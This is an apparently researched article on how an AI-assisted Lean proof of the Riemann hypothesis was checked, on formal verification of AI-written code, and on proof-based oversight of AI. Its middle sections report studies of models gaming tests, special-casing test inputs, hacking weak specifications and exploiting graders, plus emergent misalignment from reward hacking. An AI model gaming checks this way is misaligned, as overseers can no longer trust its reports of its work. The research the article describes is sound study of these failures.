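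The archive has 175,187 modules (Lean files). *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, as a treemap* counts 17,374,215 lines in total, about seven times as many as Mathlib has. One short module states five theorems, and the rest of the archive is there to prove them. Two of the five are the Riemann hypothesis, once in Mathlib's wording and once in Alpöge's. The other three are similar claims about Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of zeta that mathematicians use to study the primes in sequences such as 7, 17, 27, 37. The proof does not cover the wider families of functions that mathematicians often include in the "generalised Riemann hypothesis".

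### The four questions

In the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), published on 21 November, the two groups declared "full confidence" in the proof. They had worked through four questions that Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had posted eight days before the release in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026):

1. Does the formal statement mean what mathematicians mean by it?
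2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove that statement?
4. Is the proof valid, or does it exploit a bug in the checker?

Buzzard uses Fermat's Last Theorem to show how a formal statement can be wrong. The theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. If someone states it in Lean for all natural numbers, it is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. People would notice that mistake because nobody could prove the statement. A statement that is too weak is more dangerous because it can still be proved. In October, OpenAI released about 290 theorems with Lean code. Buzzard counts about 38 whose code does not state the main result of the paper, though OpenAI never said that it did.

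Reading a statement can also take a lot of work. To be sure what a recent Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups proves, someone would have to read about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who had carefully checked the hardest ones. The statement of the Riemann hypothesis was much easier to check, because Mathlib already contained one that number theorists and Lean experts had examined.

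Compiling shows that the archive is complete and that Lean can turn it into a proof. Even this step requires unusual hardware for a proof of this size. When Buzzard tried to compile Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory, and he made no claims about the proof until the company lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes. Andrew Sutherland of MIT compiled Alpöge's archive without errors by 16:43 UTC on the day of its release (Sutherland, 2026, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). By the next day, dozens of people had done the same, and all got the same plain-text export.

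The third question is whether the theorems mean what their names suggest. For example, if the archive came with a doctored copy of Mathlib in which zeta was never zero, its proof of the hypothesis would show nothing about the real zeta function. Sutherland compared all 8,322 Mathlib files in the archive with the official copies and found them identical byte for byte. Volunteers also wrote a separate file that contains the five statements and imports only Mathlib. Comparator and a similar mode of con-leche, a new checker, confirmed that the archive proves exactly those statements. The theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.

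### Results from the checkers

The export takes up 61.6 gigabytes. Sutherland had these results by 22:05 UTC on the day of the release:

| Checker | What it read | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lean's official kernel | Compiled modules | Accepted all 175,187 |
| lean4lean | Compiled modules | Accepted all 175,187, five of them at the second attempt |
| nanoda | Full export | Accepted in 27 minutes 42 seconds on 80 threads |
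| con-leche, newest version | Full export | Accepted in 3 minutes 15 seconds on 64 threads |
| con-leche and con-ron, as shipped with Lean 4.36 | Full export | Declined |
| Lean's official kernel | Full export | Still running |

Con-leche accepted 1,468,418 declarations (individual definitions and theorems) at about 7,500 a second. If every thread was busy throughout, Con-leche used 3.5 hours of processor time and nanoda used 37 hours.

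Lean4lean stopped at five modules because it limits the number of steps in any one calculation. Those modules contain yes-or-no questions that a checker has to settle by computing the answer, and the computations exceeded the default limit. Reaching the limit is not evidence for or against the proof's correctness. Sutherland raised the limit and all five modules passed.

The older copies of con-leche and con-ron declined the file because they did not support one type that the proof uses. Members of this type are built from functions that return members of the same type, like a tree in which every fork has one branch for each natural number. Declining the file made the older copies incomplete but did not make them unsound. The newer con-leche supports such types.

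The official kernel was slow because it runs on a single thread. It had already accepted every compiled module, but checking the export is the safer test, as Hanson's malformed number had shown. The communities' statement of 21 November lists the official kernel among the checkers that had accepted the export, but Maier writes that such runs and the last stage of the full comparator run were unfinished on the morning of 22 November. The discrepancy matters little because Nanoda, con-leche and an updated con-ron had accepted the same file, and on 26 November the official kernel accepted a shorter proof of the same theorems.

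Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo started again from Alpöge's archive on different computers. He compiled it, listed its axioms, replayed every module through the official kernel and ran nanoda. He reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that all four checks finished without errors on 21 November.

### Checkers that come with their own proof

The Collatz disproof showed that two separately written checkers can both accept a false proof. Unlike those checkers, con-leche comes with a mathematical proof that it will never accept a false one. Claude wrote both con-leche and that proof under Joachim Breitner's supervision. Lean has included con-leche since October (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*).

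The proof translates Lean's logic into set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics. Each type becomes a set, and the type's members become the set's elements. In Lean, a statement is a type whose members are its proofs, so a proved statement becomes a set with at least one element, while False becomes the empty set. Claude proved that whenever con-leche accepts a collection of definitions and theorems, this translation works for all of them. If con-leche accepted a proof of False, the empty set would have an element, which is impossible. The argument rules out both programming mistakes in the checker's algorithm and a contradiction in the rules that the checker applies.

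The guarantee assumes that set theory is free of contradictions, which is why the communities describe it as "relative to set theory". Some such assumption is unavoidable, because Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that a consistent system able to express ordinary arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. A contradiction in set theory would also undermine many other proofs.

This is partly circular, because Lean's official kernel checked the proof about con-leche. But for a bug in that kernel to let a false proof of the Riemann hypothesis through, the bug would have to hide an error in the proof about con-leche, con-leche would need a real flaw in the same place, and Alpöge's archive would have to exploit that flaw.

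The proof also covers only the algorithm, not the compiled program that the computer runs. Lean's compiler or its memory management could still spoil the result, as the overflowing memory counter did in August. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into a Rust version, con-ron, and used a tool called Aeneas to prove that con-ron follows the same algorithm. Rust's compiler is very unlikely to have the same fault as Lean's, so de Moura recommends running both versions.

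*Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes an earlier design in which the checker had to justify each step in set theory as it ran, because it had no general proof of correctness. It could handle a good part of Mathlib, but the extra work made it too slow. A proof about the checker itself has to be done only once. Con-leche checks the whole of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads and executes about 30 percent fewer instructions than the official kernel.

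Claude thus contributed to both the proof of the Riemann hypothesis and the fastest program for checking it, and Sutherland and Rubinstein both used Claude to run their tests. Anyone with about 100 gigabytes of memory can download the export and run Bailey's independent checker, nanoda, so the outcome does not depend on Claude's judgement. Breitner adds that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked.

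### The nineteen lines people had to read

No checker can tell whether the theorem in the file is really the Riemann hypothesis, so somebody has to read it. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* puts the five statements and the definitions they use at nineteen lines, or about one for every 900,000 lines of proof. The most important is Mathlib's definition of the hypothesis, which has five parts:

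| In Lean | In words |
|---|---|
| `∀ (s : ℂ)` | For every complex number s, |
| `riemannZeta s = 0` | if zeta is zero at s, |
| `¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)` | and s is not −2, −4, −6 and so on, |
| `s ≠ 1` | and s is not 1, |
| `s.re = 1 / 2` | then the real part of s is ½. |

Without the clause about negative even numbers, the statement would be false, because ζ(−2) = 0 and the real part of −2 is not ½. The formula uses n + 1 because Lean's natural numbers start at 0, so n = 0 gives −2 and n = 1 gives −4. With −2n instead, the clause would also have excluded s = 0. That would have been harmless, since ζ(0) = −½, but the same oversight ruins the version of Fermat's Last Theorem in Buzzard's example.

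The clause s ≠ 1 has a stranger history. Zeta grows without limit as s approaches 1: ζ(1.01) is about 100 and ζ(1.001) about 1,000. Mathematicians call such a point a pole and say that zeta has no value there. In Lean, however, a function needs a value for every input, and Lean sets 1/0 equal to 0. Mathlib constructs zeta by a formula that subtracts 1/(1 − s), the term responsible for the pole. At s = 1 that term becomes 0, and the rest of the formula gives

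ζ(1) = ½(γ − log 4π) ≈ ½(0.577 − 2.531) ≈ −0.977,

where γ is Euler's constant. The number is an accident of the construction and has no mathematical significance.

When David Loeffler first announced a formal statement of the hypothesis, he left out the clause s ≠ 1, as Loeffler and Stoll (2025) recall in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*. Buzzard and the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg pointed out the problem. If the construction had given the zeta function the value 0 at s = 1, that point would have counted as a zero with real part 1, and the formal hypothesis would have been "trivially false". An AI system asked to settle it could have disproved it in a few lines, and every checker would have correctly accepted the disproof. Loeffler and Stoll warn that AI may exploit misstatements like this. In this case, Mathlib contains a proof that the value is not 0, so the statement means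 the same with or without the clause.

The statements about Dirichlet L-functions needed more care because three of them come from the release rather than Mathlib. Two of these apply only to zeros whose real part is strictly between 0 and 1, and would be false if they also allowed a real part of exactly 0. For example, the odd terms of the zeta series, 1 + 1/3^s + 1/5^s + …, give a Dirichlet L-function equal to (1 − 2^−s) ζ(s). The factor in brackets is zero at s = 0 and at evenly spaced points directly above and below it. Artificial Wasteland removed the clauses one at a time and proved in Lean that counterexamples like these appear.

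A reader also has to trust the definition of `riemannZeta`, which is much longer than nineteen lines. Mathlib proves that this function equals the series wherever the real part of s is greater than 1, and that it is differentiable everywhere except at 1. Only one function has both properties, so a reader who accepts those two theorems can ignore how the function is constructed.

People who still distrust Mathlib's zeta can use Robin's inequality, which does not involve zeta. It is the claim that for every whole number n above 5,040, the divisors of n add up to less than e^γ · n · log log n, using natural logarithms. The inequality fails at 5,040, where the divisors add up to 19,344 and the bound is 19,237, but holds at 10,080, where they add up to 39,312 and the bound is roughly 39,880. Guy Robin proved in the 1980s that the claim is true exactly when the Riemann hypothesis is. Volunteers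 combined Alpöge's proof with an earlier formalisation to derive Robin's inequality in Lean, and Maier reports that the result passed a full comparator run. Together with Robin's published theorem, that result implies the Riemann hypothesis as mathematicians understand it.

### The 76,000-line version

Much of the original archive was padding or roundabout reasoning, which deleting unused code could not fully remove. *News from the front lines of AI disruption* (Dehaye, 2026) reports that volunteers had cut the archive by only about a fifth by 26 November. On 25 November, Luke Sernau of Anthropic had published a complete rewrite, made with colleagues and Claude, in two editions. The readable edition has about 300,000 lines of code, plus explanations, and the compact one has about 76,000, less than half a percent of the original.

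More people can check the new version of the proof because it needs much less computing power. Jay (2026) writes in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* that the original took 21 hours to compile on a powerful rented server. The new version takes one or two hours on a 12-core computer with 24 gigabytes of memory, if Mathlib is already installed.

Rubinstein compiled the compact edition and ran comparator in its strictest mode. After five hours, comparator had confirmed the five statements, and all six kernels had accepted the proof: nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche, con-ron and two variants of the official kernel. His university's computers do not allow comparator's sandbox, so he ran comparator without it, but Sutherland got the same result inside the sandbox on two machines. These runs completed the checks that had taken so long on the original.

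The two proofs use different versions of Mathlib. Sutherland compared the versions and found that the main definitions were the same but some lower-level ones differed. He has not formally checked that the versions are equivalent. This gap is small because the zeta function's basic properties determine it completely, however a library constructs it.

Further shortening has been slow. By 27 November volunteers had merged more than 2,000 changes into the readable edition, but it was still about 480,000 lines long, including comments. Dehaye, who once worked on the zeta function, thinks the next big reduction will need a new idea.

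### How much of the proof mathematicians understand

Sutherland put the chance that "anything is fishy here" at approximately zero. But Buzzard said a few days after the release that "we don't even know why the theorem is true" (quoted in McBurnett 2026, *After the heroes*). Terence Tao listed three AI-assisted results from the same day in order of how well people had digested them, with this one last (Tao 2026, *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*).

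The proof's overall plan is already fairly clear. *How the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis is put together* (2026) explains that the proof first bounds certain weighted sums over the primes from above. In stretches arbitrarily far along the number line, such a sum exceeds its expected value at any point x by at most a little more than the square root of x. A zero of the zeta function with real part 0.7 would make the sum swing up and down by about x^0.7. At x = 10^20 that is a swing of 10^14, but the bound allows only about 10^10, so no such zero can exist. The same reasoning rules out every zero to the right of the line with real part 1/2. The zeros other than the negative even numbers come in pairs that mirror each other across this line, so none of them lie to its left either.

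Number theorists have long known how to do these later steps. The hard part is the upper bound, which the proof obtains from a chain of "theta lifts". A theta lift turns one highly symmetric function into another, and the number of lifts in the chain grows like the square root of x. Nobody, including Alpöge, can yet explain this part from beginning to end.

Rubinstein has begun to write out the proof. The second draft of his guide, written with the help of three AI systems, is 265 pages long and covers only the zeta function. It derives the hypothesis from an upper bound on a sum over prime powers, then reduces that bound to thirteen smaller claims in the language of classical number theory. The guide does not fully prove any of the thirteen, so readers have to rely on the Lean code for them. By October, experts had got much further with an AI proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker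 statement that the zeros stay at least a fixed distance from the line with real part 1. They had worked through that proof by the time Quanta Magazine published *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026).

A readable proof can still be wrong. On the day of Alpöge's release, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page proof of the generalised hypothesis that the mathematician Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Readers using AI models reported problems in it within about eight hours, according to Torres (2026) in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. Torres also describes a paper in which Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result did not correspond to the written one. A readable account of Alpöge's proof will need its own checking, because the certificate covers only the Lean version.

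The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof must be intelligible and give people insight, and that the AI proofs so far meet neither requirement. This is partly a dispute about the word "proof", and how much it matters depends on how someone wants to use the result. Results that assume the Riemann hypothesis for zeta or Dirichlet L-functions depend only on its truth, so they now hold without the assumption. But anyone who wants to adapt the method to another problem has to know how it works.

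In a lecture that McBurnett quotes, Tao asked mathematicians to value digesting proofs more and being first less, so that a result eventually gets "its right proof rather than its first proof". Alpöge plans to write the argument up properly and expects that it can be greatly simplified and that the method will extend to more families of L-functions. If Claude also does most of the work of extending it, mathematicians may have several more such theorems before they understand the first.

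## AI-written code: test suites and a proved compression library

Mathematicians had agreed on a statement of the Riemann hypothesis long before Alpöge and Claude proved it in November 2026, but few computer programs come with a precise statement of what they should do. Their developers usually have a rough description and a test suite, a set of example inputs with the expected outputs. A test suite is a strict check, because a program either returns exactly those outputs or fails. A machine-checked proof about the program is another strict check. The choice between them matters more now that AI writes so much code. Google and Microsoft both say that AI writes 25 to 30 percent of their new code, according to Leonardo de Moura's essay *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026).

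### Two checks on a sorting function

Suppose someone asks for a function that sorts a list of numbers in ascending order, and supplies three tests:

- [3, 1, 2] must give [1, 2, 3];
- [2, 3, 1] must give [1, 2, 3];
- [3, 2, 1] must give [1, 2, 3].

A program that ignores its input and always returns [1, 2, 3] passes all three tests. A fourth test with [5, 4] would expose it, but another program could pass all four by storing a table of the expected answers, and more tests would only require a longer table. There are about 2 × 10^96 lists of ten 32-bit numbers, so any test suite covers almost none of them.

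A proof can cover every list because it is an argument about the code and doesn't require running it. For example, a function might sort by inserting one number at a time into a list that is already in order. The proof that it works has two cases. In the first, the list is empty, so it is in order. In the second, the list is a number followed by a shorter list. If the function has sorted the shorter list correctly, placing the number in front of the first one that is at least as large keeps everything in order. Every list fits one of these cases, so the proof covers lists of any length.

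What such a proof is worth depends on the specification. Suppose it requires only that the output be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement for every input, because an empty list has nothing out of order, and Lean would rightly accept the proof. Adding that the output must contain the same numbers as the input is still not quite enough. The program could turn [2, 1, 2] into [1, 2] and lose one of the 2s. The repaired specification requires every number to appear as often in the output as in the input:

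```
theorem sort_correct (xs : List Nat) :
    (sort xs).Pairwise (· ≤ ·) ∧ (sort xs).Perm xs
```

The first half means that no number is larger than any number after it. The second half means that the output is a rearrangement of the input. Only one output satisfies both for each list, so any program that meets the specification must sort, but it can still be uselessly slow. For example, a program could meet the specification by trying every arrangement until it finds the sorted one. A list of 20 numbers can have 2.4 × 10^18 arrangements, so this would take up to 77 years at a billion per second.

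Tests that the programmer can read are like a passport's check digits, because any generator can work out what will pass. But a program can be proved to meet the repaired specification only if it actually sorts.

Until recently, such proofs took too much work for most programmers. The developers of seL4, an operating system kernel, spent about ten times as long on proving it correct as on designing and writing it, according to ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026). The same post describes a decompressor for the Zstandard file format, written in Lean. One step of decompression builds a table, and the format's official description gives three sample tables, which became ordinary tests. AI models then proved that every table the code can build has four properties, such as being the right size. This took about 20 minutes and a fraction of a $20 monthly subscription. The models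 had to rewrite some of the code to make it easier to reason about, and the finished program ran ten times slower than the standard one.

### Models that pass impossible tests

Reward hacking means earning a high score by exploiting the grader instead of doing the task. It is hard to measure because someone normally has to judge whether each passing program really does the task. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) avoided this problem in *ImpossibleBench* by using tests that no program could pass while following the written task. They took competition problems from LiveCodeBench and real bugs in open-source projects from SWE-bench, and had an AI model alter the tests to contradict the written task.

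The "one-off" version of a task changes one expected answer to a wrong one, so a test that required f(2) = 4 might now require f(2) = 5. The "conflicting" version keeps the correct test and adds the wrong one, so a function would have to return two different values for the same input. Zhong and colleagues instructed the models to follow the written task, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was flawed. A model could pass only by breaking these instructions, so the researchers counted every pass as cheating.

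GPT-5, the most capable model tested, cheated on 76 percent of the one-off tasks and 54 percent of the conflicting tasks from SWE-bench, but on only 2.9 percent of the one-off tasks from LiveCodeBench. Some models mostly edited the tests, while others more often wrote code that recognised a test and returned the expected answer, or used subtler tricks to pass. More capable models generally cheated more, although newer Claude models cheated less than an older one. Models were also more likely to cheat on the impossible version of an easy task than on that of a hard one.

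How developers set up the task greatly affected how often models cheated. When loosely instructed to follow the specification and pass all the tests, GPT-5 cheated on 92 percent of the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks. Under the strict instructions, it cheated on only 1 percent, but OpenAI's o3 still cheated on 33 percent. On SWE-bench, letting models hand a flawed task to a human cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 54 to 9 percent but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Making the tests read-only stopped models from editing them but not from writing code to fit them. Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero because models could no longer copy the answers from them. It also made the models worse at the original tasks, where reading the tests can legitimately help.

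*Truthgate* (Ghosh, November 2026) reports how often three current Claude models cheated on the impossible LiveCodeBench tasks. Sonnet 5.5 cheated on 39 of 180 tasks (21.7 percent), Opus 5.5 on 2.8 percent and Haiku 5.5 on 1.7 percent. All three cheated only on one-off tasks, where Sonnet's rate was 43 percent. Sonnet's code treated the altered test as a special case, which cannot satisfy two contradictory tests.

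Ghosh then tried adding different sentences, one at a time, to Sonnet's instructions. Without them, Sonnet had cheated 22 times on 60 one-off tasks. With them, it cheated between 1 and 8 times, depending on the sentence, and solved the original tasks as often as before. The most effective sentence told it not to special-case tests. Ghosh's setup differs from Zhong and colleagues', so comparing their rates does not show whether models now cheat less.

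*BAITBENCH* (2026) tested whether models cheat less when they have an alternative, using machine-learning tasks that contained optional shortcuts. The share of cheating solutions ranged from 20.8 percent for Kimi K2.5 to 76.1 percent for Claude Opus 4.6, and five of the seven agents exceeded 50 percent. A prompt that stressed valid results lowered the rate by only about six percentage points. These figures are less certain than those from ImpossibleBench because judges had to decide which solutions counted as cheating.

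Cheating can also spread between agents. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) reused ImpossibleBench problems in experiments with 20,111 agents, all instructed not to special-case test inputs or bypass the tests.

### When training rewards the exploit

Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever scores high, and an exploit can score as high as an honest solution. Suppose a model solves a hard problem honestly in 1 attempt out of 100 and passes by a loophole in 4. Four-fifths of the rewarded attempts use the loophole, so training mostly reinforces it.

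In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, on coding tasks with exploitable graders. Its cheating rate on the impossible LiveCodeBench tasks rose from 3 to 38 percent. Models that they had first trained to follow a written constitution, which included a rule never to game an evaluation, also learned to cheat. Continuing to reward these models during the coding training for following the constitution did not reduce the cheating, though they still cheated less than the original model on a set of simple written tasks.

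In November 2025 MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*. According to Ghosh's summary of the study, a model that learns to exploit graders in real production coding environments can start to misbehave more broadly. Researchers call this "emergent misalignment" because nobody trained the model to misbehave outside the coding tasks.

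*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports the same effect in separate experiments. Misalignment scores rose clearly when a model began to exploit its grader, but not in runs where the model never learned to do so. The experiments also tested a remedy called inoculation prompting, in which the training prompt presents the exploit as acceptable, so that learning it should not teach the model to break rules in general. Models trained this way still learned the exploit, but their misalignment scores were very close to those of models that never learned it.

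Training a model in advance on synthetic documents convinced it of the same idea, that exploiting graders was compatible with good behaviour. The model defended this belief in debates, but the belief did not prevent the wider misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) argues that common remedies can hide misalignment, which then reappears only in contexts with certain triggers, so even a good score after treatment may be misleading. Developers therefore have good reason to remove the exploit from the grader instead of relying on a remedy for its effects.

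### Training against a proof checker

In his essay, de Moura recommends using proofs, arguing that a sufficiently adversarial system can overfit to any fixed set of tests, but that "A proof cannot be gamed." His example is a C compiler (a program that turns C code into machine instructions) that Anthropic's AI agents wrote in two weeks. The compiler has 100,000 lines and can build a working Linux, but de Moura says it hard-codes values to satisfy its test suite.

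Others worry that training a model against any strict check also trains it to search for the check's flaws. De Moura's *Lean* (2026), a set of slides from a March talk, quotes the mathematician Terence Tao on why proof assistants must not have backdoors: "reinforcement learning is just so good at finding these backdoors." Later that year, people and AI models found kernel bugs, which show that Tao's concern was justified.

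The best reply is that a proof checker has far fewer flaws to find than a visible test suite. When tests are visible, a model can copy the expected answers in every task. A proof checker might have a few obscure bugs that a model would almost never trigger by accident. If the loophole in the earlier example worked once in a million attempts instead of 4 times in 100, nearly all the rewarded attempts would be honest, and training would reinforce honest work. Developers can also fix a checker's bug for all tasks at once. Until they do, however, a bug that lets a model prove False works on every task, so a model that finds it even once has a strong incentive to use it again.

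This reply is about the checker and does not help with a bad specification. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained a small open model to write programs in Dafny, a language in which programmers state what a program must do and an automatic solver fills in most of the proof. The model received a full reward if its program passed the verifier and a partial reward if it only compiled. Over about 200,000 calls to the verifier, the average reward on held-out tasks rose from 2.2 percent to a peak of 58.1 percent.

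Tan then examined the model's answers to five held-out tasks. The specification for one task, about packing cowbells, required only a non-negative answer, and the model returned 0. Another task asked for the remaining area of a farm. Its specification included a function that calculated the answer, ab − a − b + 1, and the model's program just called that function. The verifier correctly accepted both programs, because they met their specifications. Tan calls this "specification hacking". Five tasks are too few to show how much of the improvement came from it.

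Tan then had Claude Opus 4.5 rate the Dafny tasks in a larger benchmark for difficulty, leaked answers and faithfulness to the original problem. Of 2,334 tasks, 1,149 passed the filter. Only 196 of the 677 tasks from the source used in the first experiment passed, though some of the rest may just have been too easy. When Tan trained a model in a similar way on the filtered tasks, its average reward peaked at 24.7 percent and ended at 9.7 percent. A larger model, which was given the verifier's error messages and up to four tries at each task, went from solving 5.4 percent of held-out tasks to solving 31.1 percent. These lower figures are better evidence of programming ability than the original 58.1 percent.

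### How often models meet a weak specification

Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) present the larger benchmark in *A benchmark for vericoding*. In "vericoding", as they use the term, an AI model receives a formal specification and writes both a program and a proof that the program meets it. The benchmark contains 12,504 specifications in Lean, Dafny and Verus, a tool for proving facts about Rust programs. On most tasks, they gave each of nine models five attempts and showed it the checker's error messages after each failure.

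| Language | Best single model | Solved by at least one of nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | Claude Opus 4.1, 67.5% | 82.2% |
| Verus | GPT-5, 30.9% | 44.3% |
| Lean | GPT-5, 17.9% | 26.8% |

Bursuc and colleagues think Lean came last mainly because models had trained on Lean proofs about mathematics rather than programs. All nine models are now more than a year old, and progress was already fast. On an older set of Dafny tasks, where the program is given and only the proof is missing, the best model's score rose from 68 percent in June 2024 to 89 percent in the 2025 tests. Current models would probably do much better on the whole benchmark.

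A model could also succeed by changing the specification, for example by replacing the requirement with one that is always true. The team kept models from editing the specification and rejected answers that switched off the checker. It also tried to stop programs from calling a function that gives away the answer, which Tan's model had done. Dafny and Verus let programmers mark a function as "ghost", so that a specification can refer to it but the running program can't call it. This helped only partly, because a specification usually contains some hint of how to meet it.

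The researchers then read a random sample of successful answers, five for each language and source. About 9 percent had a specification that was too weak, and another 15 percent had one badly translated from another language. The models received only the formal specification, without a description in words, so a trivial answer to a weak specification was not cheating. Weak specifications can still inflate the scores, however. GPT-5 solved 38.0 percent of a separate set of 4,006 Lean tasks with weaker specifications, about twice its rate on the main Lean tasks, although the two sets also differ in other ways.

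A specification can also be too strong. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) points out that a verifier may then reject a correct program, just as it may approve a wrong one when the specification is too weak. Developers can look for both faults by testing the specification itself. For example, a specification that only requires a sorting function's output to be in ascending order is too weak, because it accepts an empty output for the input [3, 1, 2]. One that requires each number to be larger than the one before it is too strong, because it rejects [1, 2, 2], the correct output for [2, 1, 2].

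*Verus-SpecGym* tests AI-written specifications by turning them into code that can run on examples like these. According to *AuXSpec* (2026), earlier work on Lean made each example into a small theorem for the computer to prove. *SpecAgent* (2026) describes a system that criticises and revises its own specifications, including those that guarantee too little even though a program provably meets them. These methods help, but examples cover only a few cases, so checking a specification against them has the same weakness as testing a program.

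De Moura suggests using a simple, slow program as the specification. He wrote three lines of code that apply a function to every item in a tree, then asked an AI model for an optimised version. The model produced 70 lines, including a proof that the two versions always give the same result. Such a specification fixes the answer for every input, so a program that always returned an empty list would fail. But it also contains a complete solution, and a model could satisfy it by calling the slow program, so someone still has to check that the new version is faster.

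### A compression library proved in Lean

In early 2026 Kim Morrison, an engineer at the organisation that develops Lean, asked Claude to convert zlib, a widely used C library for compressing data, into Lean. Claude had no special training in proving theorems and received little human guidance.

De Moura's essay describes four steps. Claude first wrote a readable Lean version of the compression format, and that version then passed zlib's existing tests. Next, Claude stated and proved theorems about the code. The fourth step was to write a faster version and prove that it gives the same results, which was still in progress when the essay appeared in February. The project is called lean-zip, and its main theorem, in simplified form, is

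decompress(compress(data, level)) = data.

This holds at every compression level for all data smaller than one gigabyte. The zlib format does not require that limit. Claude's proof used a counter to cap the number of steps, and the one-gigabyte limit was enough to complete the proof.

The equation does not fully specify a compression library. Two functions that return their input unchanged also satisfy it, although they compress nothing. They would fail the test suite because they could not read or write real zlib files. The tests show that the program works with the actual format for a limited number of files, while the theorem shows that it never loses data, whatever the file contains.

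### Two bugs outside the proof

In April, Kiran Gopinathan used Claude to look for bugs in lean-zip by fuzzing, which means running a program on many altered inputs to find any that make it fail. Gopinathan first removed the theorems and documentation so that Claude would not learn that the code was proved correct and give up. Sixteen fuzzers ran for about 19 hours and tried more than 105 million inputs.

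They found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code, as Gopinathan reports in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*. Claude, unaware of the proofs, called it one of the most memory-safe programs it had analysed. But the fuzzers did find two bugs elsewhere:

| Part of the program | What the proofs cover | What the fuzzers found |
|---|---|---|
| Compression and decompression | Recovery of the original data | No memory errors |
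| Parser for ZIP archives | Nothing | A crash when a file claims an enormous size |
| Lean's runtime | Nothing, because it is in the trusted base | A heap buffer overflow |

A ZIP archive records the size of each file inside it. Lean-zip's parser requested that much memory without comparing the recorded size with the archive's real size. A 156-byte archive could list a file size of several exabytes and crash the program. An attacker could use this for a denial of service, making the program unavailable to its users. The standard unzip program checks the size first. Lean-zip's proofs did not cover the parser, so the fault was a missing specification.

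The second bug was more serious. A compiled Lean program relies on a C++ runtime that manages memory, among other things. To create an array of bytes, the runtime added 24 to the requested size. If the request was close to the largest number the machine can represent, the sum wrapped round to about 23. The runtime then reserved only that many bytes but allowed the program to write far more data, overwriting whatever was stored next to them. This is a heap buffer overflow, which attackers can sometimes use to take control of a program.

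The overflow affected every version of Lean 4 up to that point and any program that read data in this way. The Lean (2026) release notes for version 4.29.1, dated 14 April, record a fix that makes Lean report that it is out of memory. The fuzzers reached both bugs through the size recorded in a ZIP archive, so a parser that checked this size would have stopped such an archive from triggering either bug. Other programs would still have been exposed to the runtime bug.

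Readers disagreed about whether Gopinathan's title was fair. Critics thought it implied that Lean had accepted a false proof, when both bugs were in code that no theorem covered. They also pointed out that the runtime is not the kernel, and that the theorem would still hold, with the same proof, after both repairs. Defenders answered that people run the whole program, and that someone who loses money to a memory error will not care which layer it was in, especially if the software came with a promise that it was correct.

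The critics are right about the proof. The theorem concerns the data that two functions return, and neither bug makes it false. But de Moura's slides for a general audience had said that AI had proved the code correct "For every possible input." Many listeners would take this to mean that the program could safely open any ZIP file, which nobody had proved. Gopinathan also agrees in the post that the proved code held up, and compares the result with a 2011 study of CompCert, a partly verified C compiler. Researchers in that study found bugs in the compiler's unverified parts but none in its verified optimisation steps.

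A rewrite in Lean also leaves the original C library unchanged for the people who use it. *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (2026) describes proofs about C code from liblzma, a library for another compression format. AI agents proved 22 theorems in Rocq, which show that parts of the decoder use memory safely and return the right results if the rest of the program meets certain conditions. During this work, the agents and their supervisors also found that the decoder had undefined behaviour when it received no input, which means the rules of C allow the program to do anything. Rocq checked the proofs, while people kept control of the specifications and approved every revision.

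## Overseeing more capable AI with machine-checked proofs

In the liblzma project, AI agents wrote the proofs while people controlled the specifications. Some researchers want to oversee much more capable AI systems in the same way. The AI could use any method to produce a program, a plan or a design, but people would use the result only if a proof checker confirmed that it met a safety specification.

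The idea is older than modern AI. In 1996 George Necula and Peter Lee introduced proof-carrying code, which lets a computer safely run a program from a stranger. The computer's owner publishes a safety policy, for example that a program may use only its own part of the memory. The stranger sends the program with a proof that it follows the policy, and the computer checks the proof before running the program. The check doesn't depend on who wrote the program. If someone tampers with the program, either the proof fails the check or the altered program still follows the policy.

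In 2023 the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro extended the idea to machines in *Provably Safe Systems*. They proposed that sensors, memory chips and processors each come with a proof, and that engineers build larger systems from these proven parts. One of their examples is a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Both then joined Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and others in writing *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024), which sets out a broader proposal called "guaranteed safe AI".

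### A world model, a specification and a verifier

Guaranteed safe AI has three components. The world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. The safety specification states which effects are acceptable. The verifier checks a proof that, if the world model is right, the system meets the specification.

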